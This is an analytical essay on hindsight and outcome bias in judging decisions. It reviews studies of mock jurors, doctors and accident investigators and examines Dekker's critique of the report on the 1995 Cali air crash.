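The original bypass comparison rested on only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases online with 692 people after registering their main predictions. Different people saw each result, which resembles real accidents, where nobody reads a matching report in which the accident didn't happen.

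People gave the physician's decision an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who read about a success would have rated the physician's decision higher than about 86% of those who read about a failure. The average rating was above zero even after a failure, so people judged the decision less favorably but still not negatively on average.

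Some features of the replication may have made the effect larger. Before rating the decision, everyone had to correctly identify whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues accept that this may have drawn attention to the result. They also tested only one medical story. Some people who read that the physician had decided objected that the patient should have had the choice, and they raised ethical objections more often after a failure (29 people) than after a success (16). Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect complaints about who made the decision, prompted by the failure. As in 1988, nobody rated the decision without knowing the result.

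The replication also complicates the claim that people show outcome bias against their own principles. Only 44 people said they probably or definitely should not take the result into account. They showed the bias (d = 0.64), but the group was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought the result should count, and the averages for the four groups ranged from 4.13 to 4.49 on a five-point scale. In their discussion, Aiyer and colleagues describe the 44 as the few who thought results were important, but their own figures show the opposite.

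People's views on whether results should affect judgement may depend on how researchers ask the question. Kneer and Skoczeń asked people to compare two stories about a man speeding through an intersection. He hit another car in only one of them, but 86% blamed him equally in both. This suggests that many people who let a result affect their judgement would not defend doing so if they saw the alternative outcome. Aiyer and colleagues' participants never saw it, and some may have thought that a question about "the outcome" was about whether the risks of surgery mattered.

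Undergraduates and online volunteers have no professional training in judging decisions, but researchers have also found outcome effects among jurors and doctors.

### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

Baron and Hershey accepted that results can sometimes be relevant to judging a decision. They divided the relevant information into three kinds. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the person judging the decision knows, which usually includes the result. Joint information is what both know. In the bypass case, the 8% risk is joint information and the patient's death is judge information. There is no actor information, so the judge cannot learn anything from the death about what the physician knew.

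The result of a decision is fair evidence about its quality when the people judging it don't know everything the decision maker knew, because the result can be a clue to the missing information. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that the managers of the exploded chemical plant had an engineer's survey putting the risk of an explosion at 15%, which would have made it indefensible to keep the plant running. Otherwise, the managers had good reason to put the risk at 3%. An explosion is five times as likely in the first case, so it changes the odds that the managers ignored such a survey from 10:90 to 50:90, raising the probability from 10% to about 36%. The explosion is evidence against the managers, though they still probably made a defensible decision.

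*Hindsight Evidence* states the rule in terms of a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a bad decision leads to the result with how often an acceptable decision does. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence about whether the decision was bad.

Baron and Hershey say that results deserve particular attention when decision makers have a motive to deceive those who evaluate them. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. A majority of the appeal judges held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. On Baron and Hershey's division, the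 dissenters had the better argument, because only the officer knew what he had seen and he had an obvious interest in how he described it. The absence of a gun would have been irrelevant if a clear video had shown what he saw.

The same test gives different results depending on whether a company has published its internal records. If the plant's records are closed, outsiders are right to suspect the managers more after the explosion, by an amount that depends on what the records might contain. If the company then publishes everything its managers knew, and the records support a risk of 3% and contain no survey, there is no longer reason to suspect that the managers ignored one. If the records do contain the survey, the decision was bad and would have been just as bad had the tank held. In both cases, the explosion adds nothing to what the published records show about the decision, and anyone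 who rates it lower because four people died is showing outcome bias.

Published records are rarely complete. A company may choose what to release, and managers may keep their worst fears out of writing. The result therefore keeps some value as evidence, depending on how much readers think is missing. A critic who relies on it should be able to name the undisclosed fact that the explosion makes more likely, such as that managers knew the valve was failing. Further documents could confirm or refute that claim, but they couldn't test the argument that managers were reckless simply because there was an explosion.

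Even with full disclosure, the explosion may show that relief valves of that type are more dangerous than anyone thought, and other plants may be right to replace them. Critics may also be right that the managers should have commissioned a survey, but as Baron and Hershey point out, an argument for gathering more information is equally true whether the result is good or bad.

In many real cases and experiments, people do not know everything the decision maker knew, which makes inference from the outcome hard to distinguish from bias. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people judged those who caused accidents to be more negligent when the outcomes were worse, and discuss whether hindsight bias or a more rational updating of judgements explains this. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) questioned other researchers' work on similar grounds. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply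 also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, their criticism was that such research had failed to show that judging by results is a bias. He argued that the criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because A leads to B, and B happened, A must have happened too. That argument is deductively invalid, but B is still evidence for A whenever A makes B more likely, and the inference about the hidden survey requires only that kind of evidence.

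### Commissions of inquiry

Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. They consider it sensible to let a bad result prompt an inquiry, because inquiries are expensive, bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, and the public usually knows little about what the decision makers knew.

Once a commission has opened the records, however, much of what only the decision maker knew (actor information) is also known to the commission (joint information), and the disaster loses most of its value as evidence about the decision. If commissioners use the disaster as a reason to investigate and then again as a reason to condemn, they count it twice. Baron and Hershey suggest that it may help to reanalyse a decision that turned out badly from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time.

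Investigating only disasters also selects on the outcome. Even someone who read a report on every disaster would not learn how many organisations had the same lapses and avoided disaster, so they could not calculate how well those lapses predict it.

Bad decisions that turn out well also go unexamined. In the card experiment, people became more willing to trust someone who had switched decks for no good reason and won. An organisation may likewise come to excuse a repeated lapse because nothing has gone wrong, as critics of NASA argued after it lost two space shuttles.

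## Jurors, doctors and investigators given the same facts with different endings

Most people in the early experiments were students with no experience of assigning fault. Jurors have a legal rule to follow and a judge to explain it, doctors who review a colleague's work know the medicine, and safety investigators examine accidents for a living. Any of these advantages might protect them from hindsight and outcome bias. Researchers have tested this on mock jurors, doctors and hospital investigators by giving them the same facts with different endings.

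### The drawbridge in Duluth

In American law, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant who skipped a precaution was negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. P has to be the probability that the defendant should have seen beforehand. Jurors already know about the accident, so they have to work out what a reasonable foresight judgement would have been.

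Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They gave 76 Stanford students a slide show with a half-hour recording by actors. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator during the winter, when no boats pass. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris jammed beneath it and threatened to dam the river. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1,000,000, so hiring one was worthwhile if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. The students only had to estimate that chance.

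Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The other 51 heard it at a trial, after the city had declined to hire one. In the first winter, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and caused a flood that damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing.

The same six witnesses gave mixed evidence in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but he couldn't remember the occasions. An engineer produced a memo recommending that the city consider a winter operator. Five years out of 60 is about an 8% chance of dangerous water each year, and the chance of a flood would be lower if it also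 required something to jam under the bridge.

Of the students acting as planners at the hearing, 24% voted to hire the operator, but 57% of the mock jurors at the trial found the city liable for not hiring one.

The students' estimates of the risk differed less than their verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski's figures imply an average estimate of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial, on either side of the 10% line. A rule with a sharp cutoff can turn a small distortion into a large difference in verdicts when the evidence is close to the cutoff. If the true risk had been nearer 1%, the same bias would probably have changed few verdicts.

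Some students may have reached a verdict first and then chosen an estimate to fit it. Those who voted for the operator or against the city gave similar average estimates in both settings (15.9% and 17.8%), as did those who voted the other way (7.0% and 6.5%). Kamin and Rachlinski accept that their data cannot rule this out, though they think hindsight bias produced the verdicts. If the verdict came first, the flood may have affected it directly, which would be outcome bias.

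A rise from 9% to 13% could even be good reasoning about the river's flood risk. Suppose that, given the testimony, the yearly risk is equally likely to be 3% or 15%, for an average of 9%. A flood is five times as likely if the risk is 15%, so after one flood the average should rise to 13%. The city should use that figure to plan for the next winter. But the judge in the recording told jurors to use the probability "given the information available at the time", when the best estimate was 9%. On those figures, the city was right not to hire an operator for the first winter and would be right to hire one for the second.

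Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a warning. At the start of the trial, the judge asked 25 of the students to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The defence lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter with no flood to prevent. Of the students who were warned, 56.0% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those at the trial who were not.

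Fischhoff got a similar result when he asked students to ignore the ending, but Kamin and Rachlinski's groups were too small to show that the warning was useless. Even if the warning really lowered the share of liability findings by 20 percentage points, groups of this size could easily have produced these figures. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that many students never did what the judge asked. In earlier experiments where thinking about other outcomes helped, people had to give reasons why those outcomes might have happened.

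The mock jurors were students, and each decided alone. They also received no instruction on the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski concede may have enlarged the difference. Some evidence suggests that real jurors are no better. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit over a police search. Both groups were more sympathetic to the man suing the police when the search had found nothing than when it had produced damning evidence against him, although the legality of a search does not depend on what the police find. At the time, nobody had tested whether deliberation reduces hindsight bias, but lawyers and their clients settle most civil suits, so individuals rather than juries often make the judgement that matters.

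### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Doctors reviewing a colleague's work already know how the job is done and how often it goes wrong, whereas a juror in the Duluth case had to learn about river ice in half an hour. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the new version made the harm permanent, and if the real harm was permanent, the patient in the new version recovered. The researchers divided the original and altered cases at random into two sets and did not tell the reviewers what the study was testing. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible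 to judge.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The more severe injury significantly lowered the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. If the invented endings had affected the ratings only by making the cases seem odd, they would probably have moved them in the same direction each time.

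Some of this shift may have been justified, because a case summary leaves out much of what happened in the operating theatre, and a permanent injury may be evidence that the anaesthetist reacted slowly.

The cases came from a long-running American study of closed malpractice claims. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains that the project depended on independent reviewers to find causes and to assess how much substandard care had contributed. Researchers also use such ratings to work out which lapses lead to harm, so biased reviewers would distort those findings as well as the verdicts on individual doctors.

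Suppose that 30% of patients with temporary injuries and 30% of those with permanent injuries had received poor care (the figures are invented). Poor care then does not predict whether an injury will be permanent, and its likelihood ratio is 1. If reviewers correctly find poor care in 30% of the temporary injuries but report it in 60% of the permanent ones, the ratio appears to be 2. Neither collecting more cases nor adding cases that ended well would correct this error, although the latter is the usual remedy for selection on the outcome. Lapses that a clerk could count, such as a maintenance note with no reply after thirty days, are less prone to this error than lapses identified only by a reviewer's judgment that the work was poor.

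Later studies have found the same effect in other kinds of medicine, though not in every case. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three case histories on a five-point scale, as if for a clinical governance meeting, where hospital staff review care. According to *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a St Emlyn's blog post about the study, clinicians were markedly more critical of identical care in some cases when the patient died, but not in a case of chest pain. It also reports that senior clinicians were as prone to the bias as junior ones.

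Banham-Hall and Stevens were concerned that reviewers may overlook errors they could have learned from if the patient survives. They were also concerned that after a death, a hospital with a legal duty to be open with the family may tell them that poor care was the cause when it was not.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports similar results from emergency physicians and general practitioners. In three of four cases, doctors who read about a bad outcome thought it had been more likely, and more of them called the care inadequate, which is consistent with both hindsight and outcome bias. The fourth case, a patient with a headache, showed no significant difference. The paper repeats an earlier suggestion by Gupta and colleagues that outcome bias is weaker when the care was excellent. If so, the bias would have the most effect on decisions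 of debatable quality, which are the ones reviewers are usually asked to judge.

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 general practitioners who supervise trainees gave six diagnostic decisions marks out of ten. Only the last sentence of each case, which gave the outcome, varied. Decisions received an average of 6.26 when they ended well and 5.25 when they ended badly, just above the highest insufficient mark of 5. Bad endings also drew more negative comments, and negative comments were about twice as likely as positive ones to be specific. Most of the feedback was about how the trainee had reached the diagnosis. Supervisors can therefore mark a trainee down because of the patient's outcome even when their detailed criticism mentions only the trainee's reasoning.

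Knowing how a case ended can even lead reviewers to see bias in other people's thinking. Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave eight ambiguous cases to members of a society for improving diagnosis. The doctors could not agree on which cognitive biases were present, and they reported twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis had been wrong. Investigators who blame a disaster on "groupthink" or "confirmation bias" may be making the same mistake, and the psychological terms make it harder to notice.

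Reviewers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Te (2022), in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*, describes moderate to high disagreement among clinicians rating the same patient's notes. The reviewers' attitudes did not significantly affect their ratings, and much of the variation remained unexplained. Hiding the outcome would remove one source of error, but a single reviewer's opinion would still be unreliable.

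### Hospital investigators

Besides reviewing files, investigators decide who was responsible and recommend what should change. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested whether the severity of an outcome affects those judgements. They recruited 212 people online: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Thirty of the experts had clinical backgrounds and had to have completed at least ten investigations to qualify.

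Lea and colleagues had every participant read about a fall, an X-ray incident and a wrong dose of a drug, along with what an investigation had found in each case. One patient came to little or no harm, one suffered severe harm and one died, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the staff were | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
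| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| How important it was to investigate | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

A death raised the rating of staff responsibility by about a quarter of a point, a small effect compared with those in the anaesthesia study. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects could add up because an investigation involves many decisions by many people. That is possible, but the experiment measured single judgements and cannot show how much the effects accumulate.

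The avoidability ratings did not change with severity, but this is not good evidence that participants had no hindsight bias. They all knew that something had gone wrong, even when the patient was unharmed, and all three averages were high. To measure hindsight bias, Lea and colleagues would have needed another group to read about the same ward on a day when nothing happened.

Participants could also choose up to five recommendations from a list of eight, two of which would punish staff. Among the experts, 14.6% chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm and 24.4% when the patient died. The figures were 12.7% and 25.4% for healthcare staff, and 25% and 34% for the public.

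Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it. Their results clearly show that experts blame staff less, with clinical experts averaging 2.82 on the five-point scale of responsibility and the public 3.67. But blaming staff less on average is different from being less influenced by the outcome. A death raised the share of experts who chose punishment by about 10 percentage points and the share of the public by 9. The expert figures rest on six and ten people out of 41, too few to show whether experts were more or less biased than the public, but they give little support to the idea that experience protects an investigator from outcome bias.

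The importance ratings raise the separate question of whether a bad result should prompt an inquiry. Baron and Hershey thought this was sensible. Lea and colleagues point out that the events in their scenarios were identical and only chance separated a death from a near miss, so there was as much to learn in either case. They worry that laws requiring an investigation only after serious harm make outcome bias official policy. That objection is strongest where a hospital already has a full report of a near miss, because a later death from the same mistake would add little information.

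### Workplace investigators

Lea and colleagues studied hospital incidents. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test with people who investigate factory accidents or air crashes. There are good experiments on workplace investigators, but they test other biases.

In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, professional investigators and undergraduates read a summary of a workplace event, which the researchers had written to point equally to a worker and to a tyre. They then divided the cause among the factors they thought responsible. Both groups tended to blame the worker. When the researchers combined their results with those of two earlier studies that used the same summary, the effect size was 0.97 for professionals and 0.32 for the others. The professionals were confident in their conclusions and believed they were being objective.

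The professionals could defend their answer by appealing to the base rate, which decides the matter when the evidence in a file is evenly balanced (a likelihood ratio of 1). Someone who has investigated many accidents and found that workers cause more of them than tyres do should lean towards the worker. But that base rate may itself be biased. If investigators tend to blame workers when the evidence is even, they will have found too many workers at fault in past cases, and their experience will seem to justify that tendency.

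In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Victoria, MacLean (2010) studied how investigators are affected by what they already know about the people or equipment involved. She first surveyed professional investigators, who usually knew the people, jobs and machines in their cases and thought this knowledge largely helped them. She then ran a mock investigation, once with undergraduates and once with professionals. Before considering the evidence and deciding on the cause, some participants learned that a worker or a piece of equipment had a history of unsafe behaviour. This information biased both groups. Teaching participants about "tunnel vision", the tendency to seek support for a first theory and neglect evidence against it, reduced the bias.

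It is hard to tell how much a worker's history of unsafe behaviour should have influenced participants without knowing how often safe workers have similar histories. The main danger of tunnel vision is that an investigator who suspects the worker may then look only for evidence about the worker, so the final report will seem to confirm a theory that nobody tested.

The tyre experiment and MacLean's did not compare people given the same file with different endings, so neither measures hindsight bias or outcome bias. The success of tunnel vision education is also no reason to expect a lecture on hindsight to work. Investigators who have learned about tunnel vision can do something specific about it, such as asking for the tyre's service history, but they have no equally simple way to stop knowing that someone died.

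Almost all these studies gave people a finished file, whereas real investigators decide which documents to request and whom to interview. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) made this criticism of earlier research in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* and developed simulated investigations in which participants gather the facts themselves. Nobody appears to have used the method to test the effect of different outcomes. If Fischhoff's students are a guide, investigators who know the ending will think different facts relevant, so they may read the same file differently and also collect different facts, which experiments with a fixed file would miss.

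### Testing the remedies

The warning in the Duluth case failed, but jurors and reviewers can try other methods. Kneer and Skoczeń compared three, using their story of the strawberry farmer who went without flood barriers. One group of participants estimated the chance of a flood before learning whether there had been one. A second group read both possible endings, one with a fatal flood and one in which the river stayed low, and then learned which had happened. A third group heard the expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5%.

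The table gives the difference in ratings between people who learned of the flood and people who learned that the river stayed low. Each cell shows the effect size (d), first without the remedy and then with it.

| Rating | Estimating the chance first | Reading both endings | Hearing the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective chance of a flood | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.10 |
| Negligence | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.60 → 0.12 | 0.61 → 0.28 |
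| Blame | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.94 → 0.48 | 0.70 → 0.38 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.18 → 0.83 | 1.22 → 0.44 | 1.18 → 0.63 |

Estimating the probability of a flood before learning the outcome helped least, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. People who had written down an estimate a few minutes earlier still revised it after they learned of the flood.

The expert reduced the difference in the estimated chance of a flood the most, but reading both endings reduced the other three differences by more, so the results only partly support Kneer and Skoczeń's conclusion that the expert worked best. In their second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, reading both endings again reduced differences in blame and punishment more than the expert did. In the flood story, the difference in negligence that remained after the expert gave a figure was 0.28. This was not statistically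 significant, but with 169 participants a real effect of about that size is still possible, so Kneer and Skoczeń go a little far when they write that the expert's figure cancelled out the effect.

Reading both endings worked and the Duluth judge's instruction did not, which is odd because the two are similar. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants had the alternative ending on the page, while the jurors had to imagine it. The participants also read a short story instead of sitting through a trial, and the study had many more participants than there were jurors. An inquiry could copy the method by having someone write a matching account in which the same people make the same decisions and nothing goes wrong. The decisions must stay the same, as they do in the flood story, where the farmer skips the barriers in both versions and only the weather differs. An account in which the plant manager replaces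 the valve would be the kind of counterfactual that tends to strengthen hindsight bias.

Courts already use experts to estimate risks, especially in medical malpractice cases. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that because an expert's figure has so much influence, courts should choose experts very carefully. They prefer a standard that requires testimony to be based on generally accepted scientific theories over one that leaves more to the judge. Kneer and Skoczeń gave their participants the right figure, but a real expert usually forms an opinion after the accident, knowing what happened. That knowledge can bias experts too, as it did the anaesthetists in Caplan and colleagues' study. An estimate from before the accident, or from a specialist who hasn't heard how the case ended, would be much better evidence of the risk as it looked at the time.

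The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who judge the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by Wexler and Schopp to split a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove hindsight bias completely, but they see enormous practical difficulties. Courts often separate liability from damages, but in 1995 none had split a trial to hide the outcome. Jurors would also guess that there had been an accident, because someone was suing. As a milder alternative, Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write down other ways events could have turned out.

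A hospital could hide outcomes more easily than a court could. It could remove the last page from a patient's notes and mix the case with similar ones that ended well, so that reviewers could not tell from the request alone that something had gone wrong. Lea and colleagues list blinding investigators to the patient's outcome, and revealing it later, among the methods that still need testing. Existing experiments support the idea indirectly, because people who do not know the ending cannot be influenced by it. They do not show whether a blinded review would work with real notes, which may contain many clues to the outcome.

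Reviewers who are told the outcome only after giving a first rating could still learn from it. For example, knowing that a patient died of a drug reaction might lead them to notice an allergy in the notes that everyone had missed. But Kneer and Skoczeń's participants still shifted their judgments after making an earlier estimate, so the first rating should stay on the record, and any reviewer who wants to change it should have to name the fact that justifies the change.

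None of this is possible for the investigators of a major disaster, who know the outcome before they start. They could at least send parts of the record, with names and dates removed, to specialists elsewhere and ask what they would have done next. That would work for a routine maintenance decision, but not for an accident so well known that any specialist would recognise it.

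## The 1995 Cali air crash and Dekker's critique of accident reports

Investigators who know the outcome can still choose how to reconstruct what led to it. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), Sidney Dekker, then a safety researcher at Linköping in Sweden, described three habits that introduce hindsight into accident reports and proposed a method for avoiding them. He took several of his examples from the official report on American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.

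### The crash

Flight 965 left Miami almost two hours late with 163 people on board. The pilots expected to land on runway 01, as the airline's flights to Cali nearly always did. According to the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, the controller cleared the plane to Cali and asked the pilots to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon on the way. The captain entered a direct course to Cali in the flight computer, which removed every point in between, including Tulua, from the display.

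About a minute later, the controller asked whether the pilots could fly a straight-in approach to runway 19 instead. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying and replied, "Yeah, we'll have to scramble to get down. We can do it." The exchange took four seconds. The pilots now had to find and study a different chart, reprogram the computer and descend faster.

The new approach led to a beacon called Rozo, which the chart marked with the letter R. One pilot entered R in the computer and chose the first beacon on the list, which the computer had sorted by distance. This was Romeo, near Bogotá, 132 miles from Cali. The computer listed Rozo only under its full name. In the dark, the plane turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending, while the pilots looked for Tulua, which they had already passed. They then turned right to get back in line with the runway, but there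 were mountains in between. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, they applied full power and raised the nose, but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had extended for the descent. The plane crashed about 13 seconds later, and only four people survived.

The report's conclusions, republished by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, list four probable causes. The crew failed to plan and carry out the approach adequately, and used the automation poorly. They failed to break off the approach despite numerous cues. They were not aware of their height, the terrain and the position of the beacons. They failed to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The report lists the vanishing beacons and the mismatched names only as contributing factors, along with the crew's efforts to save time and the extended speedbrakes.

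### Counterfactuals as explanations

Dekker objects to investigators offering counterfactuals as explanations. His example is USAir Flight 1016, which crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994 after meeting windshear, an abrupt change in the wind. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote that the plane could have got through if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular level of thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. That describes what the aircraft could do, but doesn't explain why the pilots flew it differently.

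Aeronautica Civil made a similar statement about the charts, writing that if the Cali crew had studied them earlier, they might have realised that they had passed Tulua and were flying between two mountain ranges, and the accident might not have happened. Dekker argues that statements like this present a confusing flight as a series of choices that the crew got wrong every time. The pilots could not see where each option led, and some of those moments may not have felt like choices to them.

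A counterfactual can show that an accident depended on an early decision, which can make the decision look predictive. If the crew had declined runway 19, they would not have been looking for Rozo. But Aeronautica Civil thought it likely that both pilots had accepted similar offers before and landed safely. Suppose that crews accept 9,000 out of 10,000 such offers and that the only crash is among those 9,000 flights (the figures are invented). Refusing would have prevented the crash. But 8,999 of the 9,999 flights that landed safely had also accepted, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Someone who knew only that a crew had accepted would have almost no reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

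### Rules and clues picked out afterwards

After an accident, investigators can also search the manuals for a rule that fits the situation, then point out that somebody broke it. If no specific rule fits, they can appeal to "good airmanship". Aeronautica Civil found that one pilot had sent the plane towards R without checking the entry or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to the airline's procedures. Dekker replies that what people do almost never matches the written guidance exactly, even when nothing goes wrong.

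Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, make the same point about other industries. They cite research that found nuclear plant maintenance staff constantly adjust rules, and sometimes break them, to get the work done. They warn that some investigators treat a departure from a rule as a cause of the accident merely because the departure occurred.

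Investigators can do the same with clues. Boeing, which built the plane, listed the signs from which the crew should have recognized that they were turning left, including a curved path on the map display, about 16 degrees of bank and moving heading indicators. Dekker distinguishes information that was physically available from information the pilots could realistically have noticed while doing their other tasks.

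A rule or clue chosen this way looks more predictive than it is because the investigator already knew what mattered. An investigator with enough rules to check could probably find a broken one on almost any flight, and a lapse that occurs on almost every flight has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

This criticism is weaker for the rule about checking computer entries, which the airline had before the crash to catch mistakes like the pilot's. Whether skipping the check predicted a crash depends on how often crews skipped it and landed safely, and Dekker gives no figure. He also leaves out some of the report's more sympathetic findings. For example, Aeronautica Civil called the pilot's choice of the first beacon on the list a "logical assumption".

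### Scattered remarks under one label

Dekker also criticises investigators for grouping scattered remarks under a label such as "hurry". Aeronautica Civil wrote that the captain wanted to hurry the arrival, apparently to limit how much the delay cut into the flight attendants' rest. It quoted, for example, his request about 15 minutes before the crash to "keep the speed up in the descent". Dekker argues that each remark had its own context and reasons, and that an investigator who looks for hurry will find it. Someone who wanted to call the same crew careful could quote the captain reading his clearance back and asking the controller whether it was "all correct", or the first officer asking about speed restrictions.

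The label makes an ordinary remark about speed look like an early stage of the crash. It can also lead readers to count the same evidence several times. Suppose each of three remarks is twice as common on flights that crash as on flights that land safely. If the remarks are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 8, but if all three merely reflect the same late departure, the combined ratio stays close to 2.

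Dekker treats this example somewhat unfairly. He writes that the fragments come from more than half an hour of the crew's performance, but the two remarks for which the report gives times are less than eleven minutes apart. He also joins two passages from the report so that the remarks appear to be its evidence for "the hurried nature of the tasks performed". In the report, that phrase follows a long list of tasks required for runway 19 and refers to how the crew carried them out after accepting that runway. The first officer said they would have to "scramble". "Hurry" reasonably describes the last five minutes, but it is much less convincing as a link between the late take-off and the crash.

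### Dekker's method of reconstruction

Dekker's alternative begins with a chronology in the language pilots would use, without psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness". Investigators write down what people said and did and how the system changed, including any automatic changes. They divide long periods into episodes and explain why they chose to start where they did.

For each episode, investigators then work out what the instruments showed and which of those readings people could have noticed. Next, they identify what people were trying to do, where their attention was and what knowledge they had in mind. People's goals may conflict, as punctuality and safety often do. Investigators bring in psychological concepts only after these steps, and they tie each one to specific evidence so that others can check it.

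The official report has enough detail to try working through the Cali crash in this way, though Dekker does not do so. The last column of the table below is an inference from what the pilots said and did.

| Time | What happened | What the crew had to go on | What they were probably trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:35 | The captain enters a direct course to Cali | A clearance that the controller has just confirmed | Follow the clearance |
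| 21:36 | The crew accepts runway 19 | Calm wind and a shorter route | Land sooner |
| 21:37 | The plane turns left towards Romeo | A chart that marks Rozo as R, and a computer list with Romeo at the top | Fly to Rozo |
| 21:38 | The first officer asks where they are | A display that no longer shows Tulua, which is behind them | Find Tulua |
| 21:40 | The captain suggests going direct to Rozo | A display without terrain, and a chart that marks high points only with dots and numbers | Get back in line with the runway |

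A fairly simple explanation for why the pilots did not notice that they had passed Tulua is that the beacon had disappeared from the screen. Boeing had already developed a remedy, a software change that kept such beacons on the display, but this plane did not have it.

All of these facts come from the report that Dekker criticises. Aeronautica Civil explained the effect of the missing beacons at length, and wrote that the captain "could not be expected to recognize" that Tulua was behind him. The report's analysis is much closer to Dekker's method than his quotations suggest. The faults he describes are clearer in the list of probable causes, which omits most of the explanation.

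Dekker's paper includes no experiment to show that his method reduces hindsight bias. Hindsight can enter at the first step, where he suggests choosing the action that, in the investigator's opinion, set events in motion. Only someone who knows the outcome can choose that action. Investigators must also imagine not knowing about the crash, and Fischhoff's students were bad at that even when they tried. Dekker accepts that any reconstruction is "a fictional story, an approximation", which others should be able to challenge. The method's main advantage is that it leaves them a trail of evidence to check.

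### Local rationality

The method rests on an idea that Woods and Cook call local rationality in *Perspectives on Human Error*. People use what they know to pursue their goals, but they notice only some of the available information, know only some of the relevant facts and recall only part of what they know. Their goals may also conflict. An action can be rational in this sense even if it breaks a rule or turns out to be a mistake.

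The Cali pilots may have had inert knowledge, which is knowledge that people have but fail to recall when they need it. In 1992, the pilots of a Thai Airways plane had flown into a mountain near Kathmandu while trying to work out their position with a flight computer. American Airlines had used the report on that crash to train more than 95% of its pilots, probably including the two on Flight 965. Those two may have understood the lesson in a classroom but failed, under pressure, to recognise that they were in the same situation, even though in hindsight the training looks like a warning that they ignored.

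Woods and Cook also describe a way to find out how common a lapse is. In 1947, military investigators were blaming pilots for a series of crashes. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones studied how pilots used their cockpits and found that poor design relatively often led them to misread instruments or operate the wrong control. The pilots often caught the mistake in time, which accident reports alone would not have shown.

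A decision can be locally rational without being good. Dekker writes that what people do must make sense to them, because "otherwise they would not do it". As worded, the principle fits any deliberate action, however reckless. The manager of the imaginary chemical plant might have left the note about the valve unanswered because he disliked the technician. That reason would have made sense to him, and an investigator should find out about it, but it would still have been a bad reason.

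### Guidance for investigators

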